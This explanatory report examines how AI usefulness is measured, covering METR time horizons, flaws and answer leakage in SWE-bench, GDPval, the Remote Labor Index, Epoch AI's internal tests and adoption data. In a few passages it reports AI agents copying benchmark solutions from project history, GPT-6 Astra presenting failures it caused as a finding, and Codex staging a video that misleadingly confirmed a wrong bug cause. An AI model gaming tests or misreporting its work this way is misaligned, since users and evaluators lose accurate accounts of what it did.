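The curve crosses 80% at 48 minutes, so this model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. Published results look similar. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

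Many users need a success rate above 80%. On the same curve, the 99% horizon of the model in the table would be 71 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would be very sensitive to faulty tasks. If design mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could reach 99%.

### What a horizon does not mean

A model's four-hour horizon describes how hard tasks are for people, not how long the model works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

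A model that succeeds in half of its attempts at four-hour tasks overall does not necessarily succeed half the time at each one. For example, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The person in the definition is also new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire, because METR gives its professionals little more than the instructions the agent receives. An employee who knows the code may do the same work much faster. The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, but repairing a complex system can count as a long task if each fix reveals the next fault. Horizons can be very different outside software, and METR expects them to range over several orders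 of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

### From a seven-month doubling to a four-month one

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Between 2019 and 2025, the best models' 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year. An exponential curve fitted these points much better than a straight line, and also better than a hyperbola, which would rise to infinity at a specific date.

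In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 (95% confidence interval 107 to 161) for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024.

This steeper trend came from remeasuring mostly the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. METR had also switched testing software, which mattered less, although GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software. A 55% change in one model's horizon is larger than many differences between successive releases, so comparisons are reliable only within one version of the test.

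### When a suite has too few long tasks

A test can measure a model's horizon accurately only if it includes tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. If a model passes nearly every task, the results give a minimum for its horizon but little information about how much longer it might be. Even in the enlarged set, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon was 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

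The estimate for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, was even less certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. But in January she had guessed that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, and less than two months later a model seemed to have reached half of that. She concluded that her forecasts for software had been much too conservative.

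Choices in the analysis also matter more near the ceiling. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. The unusable estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, described earlier, are also from June.

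### The November 2026 update

METR responded with a new set of tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year.

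The new doubling time of about 110 days does not by itself show that progress is speeding up, because it lies between Time Horizon 1.1's estimates of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. Some news accounts compare it with a doubling every four months in the original chart, but the original figure was seven months, and four is roughly the later estimate for recent models. How long the tasks take humans is also still uncertain. Faisal notes that most of the times in the new set are estimates, which is hard to avoid when one measurement can take a professional a week or more.

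METR also added tasks that require judgement, where no program can check the answer. In one, models designed new AI tests for METR to use in its own research, and METR's staff rated the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff considered none of them useful. Faisal agrees that none was good enough to use, but adds that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. The two accounts are compatible if a design above the bar is promising but still not good enough for METR to run. In that case, the models had improved a good deal at this task but had not yet saved METR any work.

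In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had already used a test of this kind in September to assess Opus 5.5 before its release. The results fit what METR had seen in June, when Mythos 5 made poor choices on an open-ended research task about which measures of success to pursue and which information to put first. METR (2026) then assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

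One explanation is that a program can reward correct code during reinforcement learning far more easily than it can reward a good choice of research direction. In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) warns against confusing weakness with slow improvement. He thinks models are only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, and that what they learn on checkable tasks partly carries over to the rest. He grants that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. The ratings of the test designs mildly support his view, since they rose within a year. But METR has only a few tasks of this kind, and nobody can calculate a doubling time from a move between two verbal grades.

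### Artificial tasks and automatic scoring

Critics object that real work rarely comes with complete instructions and a program that checks the result. METR agrees that its own tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work. In the 2025 paper, agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work their performance dropped substantially when people judged the result as a whole. A colleague may reject code that passes its automatic tests. METR studied this problem more directly in its experiments with working developers, covered below.

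METR defends the trend by arguing that it may hold even where the level does not, since other fields showed similar exponential growth with longer or shorter horizons. However, a horizon makes sense only where longer tasks are harder for the model. In its comparison of fields, METR left a benchmark out of the main analysis if β was below 0.25 for more than half of the models. At a β of 0.25, the 80% horizon is about 47 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so a model's "task length" depends almost entirely on the chosen success rate. Fields where human time is a poor guide to difficulty are therefore left out of the evidence for a general trend. A later section discusses whether horizons form a true scale of ability even within software.

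### How much the human times matter

METR treats the average time successful people take on a task as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for the small number of attempts, failed attempts and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, because their confidence intervals widened by 14% and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

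The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves because an error that changes every task length by the same factor doesn't affect it. If every task really takes half as long as METR thinks, horizons of one hour and eight hours become half an hour and four hours, which are still three doublings apart.

METR's averages of people's times leave out failed attempts, so they understate the difficulty of a task that half of the people fail. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, their times would make those tasks look too short, and the horizons would be longer and would have grown faster than METR's graph shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

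### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can also study how agents handle work given to them by the companies' own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, does this for the company's researchers. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. Faisal reports that OpenAI acknowledged its models did worse on these tasks than on the more easily checked ones in METR's original set.

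Three days later, the author and investor Ramez Naam attacked the forecasts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), using such data from OpenAI's post and from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, Google's document describing the model. Faisal gives Naam's horizons at 80% success as about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI after an adjustment. Estimates based on METR's graph were 41 and 33 times as long, or about six and nine hours. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a machine has to be able to mark them.

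Naam took the six and nine hours from estimates that convert the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score calculated from a model's results on many benchmarks, into a horizon. METR did not measure these horizons itself, and critics have questioned whether the ECI is the right basis for them. METR's November results suggest that the conversion is roughly right, at least for OpenAI's models. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is a 40-hour working week, a β of 0.6 puts its 80% horizon at about eight hours.

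The gap looks larger at an 80% success rate than at 50%. OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. A horizon of nine hours at 80% corresponds to about 44 hours at 50%. If OpenAI's two figures describe the same agents, the gap at 50% is still large, at roughly 20 times.

Another objection is that some of the tasks researchers delegate may be impossible, for instance because the necessary data does not exist. METR tries to remove such tasks, but a company's records include them. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours on possible tasks. If one task in ten is impossible at every length, its 50% horizon falls to 7.7 hours and its 80% horizon to 54 minutes. If one in five is impossible, the agent cannot reach an 80% success rate at any task length.

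If one task in ten were impossible, the 50% horizon would be between eight and nine times the 80% horizon. This roughly matches OpenAI's figures, which are a little over two hours at 50% and 16 minutes at 80%. Vague instructions could have the same effect. Either explanation accounts for a factor of only about two, reducing the 33-fold gap to about 15-fold.

The rest may come partly from the people in the comparison. METR times people who are new to the task, while a researcher at OpenAI knows the company's code and may need far less time for the same work. If outsiders take three times as long, the gap shrinks from a factor of 15 to a factor of 5, but nobody has published the timings needed to check that figure. The remainder would then reflect Naam's explanation, that real research is messier than a benchmark. His ratios are good evidence against reading METR's horizons as the length of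 job an agent can do reliably inside a company, which METR also advises against, but weaker evidence that METR has mismeasured the tasks it uses.

Naam's claim about growth matters more for forecasts, because a constant gap would only delay the predicted dates. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict, and Faisal estimates that the gap has widened roughly threefold since June. If the internal horizon grew at all, the predicted one must have more than tripled in about four months. METR's own trend, a doubling every 3.6 months, would have multiplied it by only 2.2, so some of the widening comes from projections that rise faster than that trend. A few months of data from one company cannot show whether the rest of the widening will last.

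In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent with a 16-minute horizon at 80% could fit this description, because a system that completes some tasks of several days may still fail at many hour-long ones. By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of it.

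Some critics replied to Naam that Anthropic may simply be far ahead. This would not affect the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with estimates for models of the same strength. It could help explain his larger ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, which compare the companies' data with an estimate for the whole frontier on 1 September (26.7 hours at 80%). Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's, and Naam calls Anthropic's redactions in METR's October assessment irresponsible.

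## Benchmarks and tests built from real work

A company deciding whether a model can do a job will usually look first at a benchmark. A high score is evidence of usefulness only if the tasks resemble the job and the scoring standard is close to what a client or employer would accept. The model must also not have seen the answers, and the test must leave room for a better model to score higher. SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard test of AI programming after its release in 2024, has had problems with all four requirements.

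### How SWE-bench Verified works

The original SWE-bench (2023) takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task starts from a bug report or feature request that a programmer has already dealt with. The model receives the text of the report or request and the project's code from before the fix, and edits the code. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model cannot see. One set failed before the human fix and passed after it, so it checks whether the model solved the problem. The other passed both before and after, so it checks whether the model broke anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

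Because the tests came with the human fix, some of them require details that aren't in the report. In one example from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), a user complained that a setting had no effect. The hidden test required a warning message with the exact wording the project's programmers chose in a later discussion, which the model could not read.

OpenAI therefore hired 93 developers to check 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each one. It discarded the 68% that at least one reviewer considered seriously flawed and chose 500 of the rest. With the best available harness, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. The new set contained more short tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar length, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible ones.

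The developers estimated that fewer than one in ten of the 500 tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. A high score is therefore much stronger evidence that a model can make small repairs to well-known Python projects than that it can design a new system or work on one for weeks.

### A maximum below 100%

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. That month OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting results on the test. Its engineers had examined 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

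The most common flaw was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one task, the tests load a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the problem description. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another task, the human programmer had fixed three problems at once, and the tests cover all three, although the model is given a description of only one.

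About 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are flawed. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be 83.6%. The slowdown looks smaller against that maximum, because the best models eliminated 69% of their remaining failures in those six months, compared with 24% when the maximum is taken to be 100%.

This is saturation, in which top models score so close to the achievable maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. Chance makes them even harder to separate, because if one treats the 500 tasks as a sample of similar ones, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, which is more than the gap that remained between the top scores and the maximum.

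The share of flawed tasks is uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, earlier estimated it at only 5% to 10%, but its page *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### Leaked answers

Scores then went well past 83.6%. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website, lists Anthropic's result for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as 95.5%. A model with that score fails about 22 of the 500 tasks, so it must pass at least roughly 60 of the 82 that OpenAI considered flawed. Some of those may have been hard but solvable, since a good programmer can sometimes guess a conventional function name. The model may also have seen the answers, because the projects, their fixes and discussions of the benchmark are public and can end up in training data. Researchers call this leakage or contamination.

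OpenAI first found signs of leakage in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not specify. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had introduced a setting of that name around version 4.1.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three models for memorized content on every task, with up to 15 turns per task. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced, word for word, a comment from the code that the human fix had changed. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced details of the problem and the exact fix. OpenAI concluded that every model it tested had been trained on at least some of the problems and solutions. It did not report how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized, so readers cannot correct the scores for memorization.

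OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in the year OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

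The best model scored 80.3%, which means it failed 144 tasks. The engineers who reviewed the tasks for OpenAI considered 249 of the benchmark's tasks broken, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of these were easy to pass because their tests checked too little to catch incomplete fixes. But the engineers named this as the main flaw in only 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, so it cannot explain all 105 passes.

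The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied the solution from the project's recorded history of changes. A model can do this even if the project was not in its training data, as long as the tester leaves that history accessible.

### Would the project accept the code?

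Even when a model passes without cheating, the result shows only that its code satisfies the tests. The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes to merge into the official version. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 pieces of code by five models from 2024 and 2025. METR mixed in 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted, and the maintainers did not know who or what had written each piece.

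The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human fixes, which suggests that their decisions are partly a matter of taste. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model whose code they accepted on 34% of tasks would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than under the automatic tests, and the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the code that passed those tests.

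Some of the rejected code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions, and some, despite passing every test, broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the problem. Claude Opus 4's code was accepted only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its failures involved only code quality.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally revises after a review. A maintainer who can get a better version by sending one comment may find rejected code quite useful. But even when METR counted code that maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to acceptance, the scores were only about half of those from the automatic tests. The newest model in the experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for models of late 2026.

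The maintainers also reviewed code that had failed the tests on 27 problems and would have accepted it in only one case. This can be reconciled with OpenAI's finding that many tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, where bad tests are more likely, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. The automatic scorer evidently accepts some bad solutions and rejects some good ones. These errors partly cancel in the total score, which can then look accurate even when the scorer is wrong about many individual tasks.

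### GDPval

Automatic tests do not work for a legal memo or a sales presentation, so *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) relied on the judgement of professionals. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and picked 44 mainly digital occupations within them that account for the most wages. People with an average of 14 years' experience in these occupations then turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request, any files needed and a finished product. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

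For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with the human expert's without being told which was which, spending more than an hour on each comparison. They rated 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 study, as good as or better than the human's. Because ties count as successes, two equally skilled people would each score at least 50% against the other, so the best model was slightly behind the experts on these tasks.

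Two experts agreed on a verdict only 71% of the time, so the researchers collected nine comparisons per task for each model. The experts could sometimes guess which product came from an AI model, for instance because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

To estimate time and cost, Patwardhan and colleagues imagined an expert who asks the model for a draft, reviews it, tries again if necessary and does the task by hand if no draft is good enough. They found potential savings of both time and money. The calculation follows the same logic as the break-even rule. Suppose a seven-hour task needs an hour of review and the model succeeds 47.6% of the time. Trying the model once, then doing the task by hand if it fails, takes 4 hours 40 minutes on average, so the expert works 1.5 times as fast. This estimate is rough, because a draft that loses to an expert's version may still be good enough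 to use.

GDPval leaves out much of what makes work difficult. Each request contains all the context the model needs, and performance fell when the researchers removed some of it. No task depends on conversations with colleagues, unwritten knowledge or a company's own software.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, as GDPval does, because many ordinary tasks do not justify the price of the most expensive models. Their benchmark, GDPx, concentrates on fields such as chip design and biology. That is a sensible way to follow the strongest models, but there is good reason to prefer GDPval's selection for estimating how much of the present economy a model could help with.

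### Preference rankings

LMArena, a website, collects much quicker judgements. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into a ranking. Rankings of this type generally use the Elo scale, which comes from chess, or something similar. If two models have ratings A and B, the chance that people prefer the first is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

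A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one that people prefer the higher-rated model, but with a 15-point lead they prefer it only 52% of the time. Models at the top of the ranking are often closer than they appear. Improvado's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* notes that LMArena's ranking of agents put Fable 5.1 first, but its margin of error overlapped with its rivals'.

A preference vote shows which answer people like better, even if both are unusable. Presentation can also outweigh accuracy. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy. Opus 4.1 came first overall, even though the judges were experts with plenty of time. Voters who cannot check the facts have to rely even more on length, formatting and tone.

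Developers can also gain by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best rating. Suppose a company enters ten equally good versions, and chance typically moves each rating by 10 points. The highest of the ten ratings will be about 15 points too high.

A checklist and a preference vote can rank the same models differently. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports both kinds of score for AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 met almost the same share of the checklist, 61.5% and 61.2%, but their Elo ratings from the preference vote were 1669 and 1800. On the usual scale, that gap means Opus 5.5 would win 68% of direct comparisons.

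### The Remote Labor Index

Freelance work offers a more practical standard, since a client has to decide whether to pay. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, in fields including 3D animation, architecture, video editing and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private to prevent leakage and use those for scoring.

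An agent receives the client's brief and files. Evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether it is at least as good, meaning that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that meet this standard. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Scale AI, which helped build the index, found that 45.6% of the failed submissions were below professional quality and 35.7% were incomplete or damaged, with truncated videos or empty folders. The automation rate has since risen quickly.

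| Model or agent | Automation rate | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Center for AI Safety, mid-2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Center for AI Safety, mid-2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety, mid-2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Anthropic, November 2026 |
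| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Anthropic, November 2026 |

The best rate grew more than sixteenfold in 13 months. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* mentions that its mid-2026 results also used stronger harnesses, so better models do not explain all of the growth. The latest rise is too large to be chance, because Fable 5.2 scored 23 points higher than Fable 5.1 and its margin of error, with 230 projects, is about six points.

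The evaluators' earlier rate of agreement shows little about how reliable the new scores are, because agents now succeed more often. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but no agent then succeeded on more than 2.5% of projects. Two evaluators who each approved a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time by chance. If they each approved a random 41%, they would agree only about 52% of the time.

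A rate of 41.3% also doesn't mean that a client could save 41.3% of the money. Scale AI reports that in 2025 Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned $1,720, which is 1.2% of the value of all the projects. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also calculate how much cheaper the whole set becomes if the client uses the cheapest successful method for each project. Suppose one project costs $100 and another $900, and an agent can do only the first, for $10. The automation rate is 50%, but the total cost falls by only 9%. This calculation still overstates the savings because it leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of the time the client needs to recognise them.

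The index also omits projects in which the freelancer has to deal with other people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Succeeding on 41.3% of these projects therefore doesn't mean a system can do 41.3% of all freelance work.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

An employer can also test models on its own staff's tasks. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher tried to hand over his own work to AI agents, which failed at every task. The group repeated the idea on a larger scale in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models tried 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and about as much background as a new employee, and got one attempt with no help.

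In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), staff graded the models' work against the requirements they would apply to a colleague. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of these requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye still count this as failure, because they would have rejected or sent back every product if a person had submitted it. They also warn that meeting 65% of the requirements may mean handling much less than 65% of the difficulty, since models tend to meet the easier ones.

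One of the mistakes shows why a high average can be misleading. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. A report like this could meet most of the requirements for format, data and code and still reach a false conclusion.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Again, no model met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

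The result "none" depends partly on which tasks Epoch keeps in the test. Epoch had dropped a simple chart-making task in October because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch removes tasks as soon as a model can do them, the test will always contain only tasks that models fail, however much work models have taken over.

### Why the results differ

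The tests disagree less than their headline numbers suggest, because each counts something different as success.

| Test | Length of task for a person | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Usually under an hour | All hidden tests pass | 95.5% (Fable 5) |
| GDPval | 7 hours on average | An expert rates the work as good as another expert's, or better | 47.6% (Opus 4.1, in 2025) |
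| Remote Labor Index | 11.5 hours (median) | A reasonable client would accept the work, and it is as good as the freelancer's | 41.3% (Fable 5.2) |
| Epoch AI's own work | Varies | The work meets every requirement for an employee | No task; 82% of requirements (Fable 5.2) |

The similar figures for GDPval and the Remote Labor Index come from models separated by more than a year of progress. In October 2025, when Opus 4.1 nearly matched experts on GDPval, the best agent in the index completed 2.5% of the projects. GDPval's tasks were shorter, came with complete instructions and mostly involved documents, while many of the index's freelance projects required video, audio or 3D design.

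The contrast is sharper between the last two rows because Fable 5.2 appears in both. It is unlikely to be due to bad luck, since a model with a 41.3% chance of success at each of the 11 tasks in Epoch's October test would fail all of them only about 0.3% of the time. The difference between the two standards explains more. In the index, a model has to match a single piece of work by one freelancer, which may itself have faults. METR's maintainers, who judged each fix on its merits, rejected almost a third of the human fixes that their own projects had accepted. Epoch uses a fixed list of requirements, and a model fails a task if it misses any one of them.

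Such a rule turns a high average into a very low success rate, just as exact-match scoring does. If a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one independently with a probability of 82%, it will meet all 20 only about 2% of the time. At 97% per requirement, it will succeed 54% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows how a model could go from passing almost none of Epoch's tasks to passing half of them while its average rose by only 15 points.

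## What adoption and field experiments show

Epoch AI's staff handed over part of their chart-making once a model usually got the charts right. Choices like this are evidence of usefulness that a benchmark cannot supply, because the people who make them have to live with the results. Many claims that a model has become useful rest on an argument from adoption:

1. People keep paying for and using what helps them.
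2. After a certain model came out, people used it much more for a certain task.
3. The model had therefore crossed the usefulness threshold for that task.

The conclusion follows only if nothing else, such as a price cut, an employer's order or curiosity, explains the rise in use. Coding agents between November 2025 and late 2026 are a good test case because several kinds of evidence cover that period.

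### Willison's account of Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, when its coding agent, Claude Code, was nine months old. Willison had not been using the agent every day, because he had to correct it so often that it did not clearly save him time. With the new model, the agent's first result was generally right, and it was faster than he was at most of his everyday coding problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models, released the same month, improved its agent, Codex, in much the same way. Willison and many others experimented with agents over the December holidays and started using them for their work in January.

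The break-even rule predicts this when a model needs fewer corrections. But Willison gives no timings, and programmers had unusual freedom to experiment over the holidays, just after both releases.

Other programmers found agents useful well before they were reliable. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking Codex in 2025 to find the change that had introduced a bug. Codex named several wrong changes, then made a video that seemed to confirm one of them. Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand and discovered that Codex had staged the video in an artificial browser. The next change Codex named was correct. Luu still considered the episode a huge time saver and began using agents more.

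### A break or a steady rise?

If Opus 4.5 crossed a threshold for many people at once, Anthropic's revenue should have started to grow faster soon afterwards. Its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $4 billion in July 2025 and just over $9 billion in January 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*). It rose to $14 billion in February (Axios, *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation*, 2026) and $47 billion in late May (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). For later months, Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) gives quarterly revenue from the company's stock-market filing.

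| Period | Change in revenue | Average growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 to January 2026 | Run rate from $4 billion to $9 billion | 14% |
| February to May 2026 | Run rate from $14 billion to $47 billion | 41% |
| Second to third quarter of 2026 | Quarterly revenue from $11.6 billion to $17 billion | 14% |

Anthropic's revenue growth sped up in early 2026, about when Willison started using agents for real work, but slowed within months. Axios reports that revenue had grown more than tenfold a year for three years, or at least 21% a month. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times that of a year earlier, so over the whole year Anthropic stayed close to its old trend, with a slow half-year followed by a very fast one.

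These totals include every use of Claude, and Anthropic released other models during the months of fastest growth. Figures for Claude Code alone would be more useful, but they are scarce. The investment site inter.capital puts Claude Code's annualised revenue at $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February. Opus 4.5 was available for only the last week of November, so programmers were already paying a great deal for agents running on earlier models.

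Prices complicate the comparison. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off revenue growth in the third quarter, lowering it from about 52% to 47%. In *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, Rijo (2026) reports that a task cost customers 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5. A customer could then buy 67% more tasks for the same money, so use can grow quickly while revenue stays flat.

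Competition also affects revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slow third quarter to stronger rivals, unpopular versions of Opus and the data-retention rules for Fable, and mentions claims that demand is weaker at that time of year. When a user moves from Claude to Codex, Anthropic's revenue falls, although agents are at least as useful to that user as before.

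Public code shows adoption across companies. *Agentic Much?* (2026) looked for traces of coding agents in 128,018 GitHub projects and found them in 22% to 29% by 21 February 2026. Most of these projects had adopted agents between March and October 2025, before Opus 4.5 was released, and the share was still rising. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, programming grew from about 11% of all tokens in early 2025 to more than half by late 2025.

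Counts of commits, which are saved sets of changes to a program, are harder to interpret. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found 850,157 commits by Claude Code from March to November 2025 and 886,122 from December to April, and lists this as growth of 4%. But the first period lasted nine months and the second only five, so the monthly average rose by nearly 90%. Even that increase does not show a break in the trend, because the earlier average includes the months when Claude Code was new and few people had it.

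*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) searched GitHub for commits in which Claude Code had added a line naming Claude as co-author. It found 7.8 million made over 13 months, more than four times the other study's total for a similar period. Results from different collections therefore can't be joined into one curve. A few people can also dominate a count. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) mentions one developer who created more projects with traces of agents than Microsoft did.

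The evidence fits a rise in use that began well before Opus 4.5 and sped up for some months after it. This is compatible with Willison's experience, because programmers differ in how high a success rate they require before they use a model. If those required rates are spread evenly between 50% and 90%, a release that raises the model's success rate from 60% to 65% persuades only one programmer in eight to start using it. Total use therefore rises gradually, even though each programmer who starts experiences a sudden change.

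### How much code AI writes

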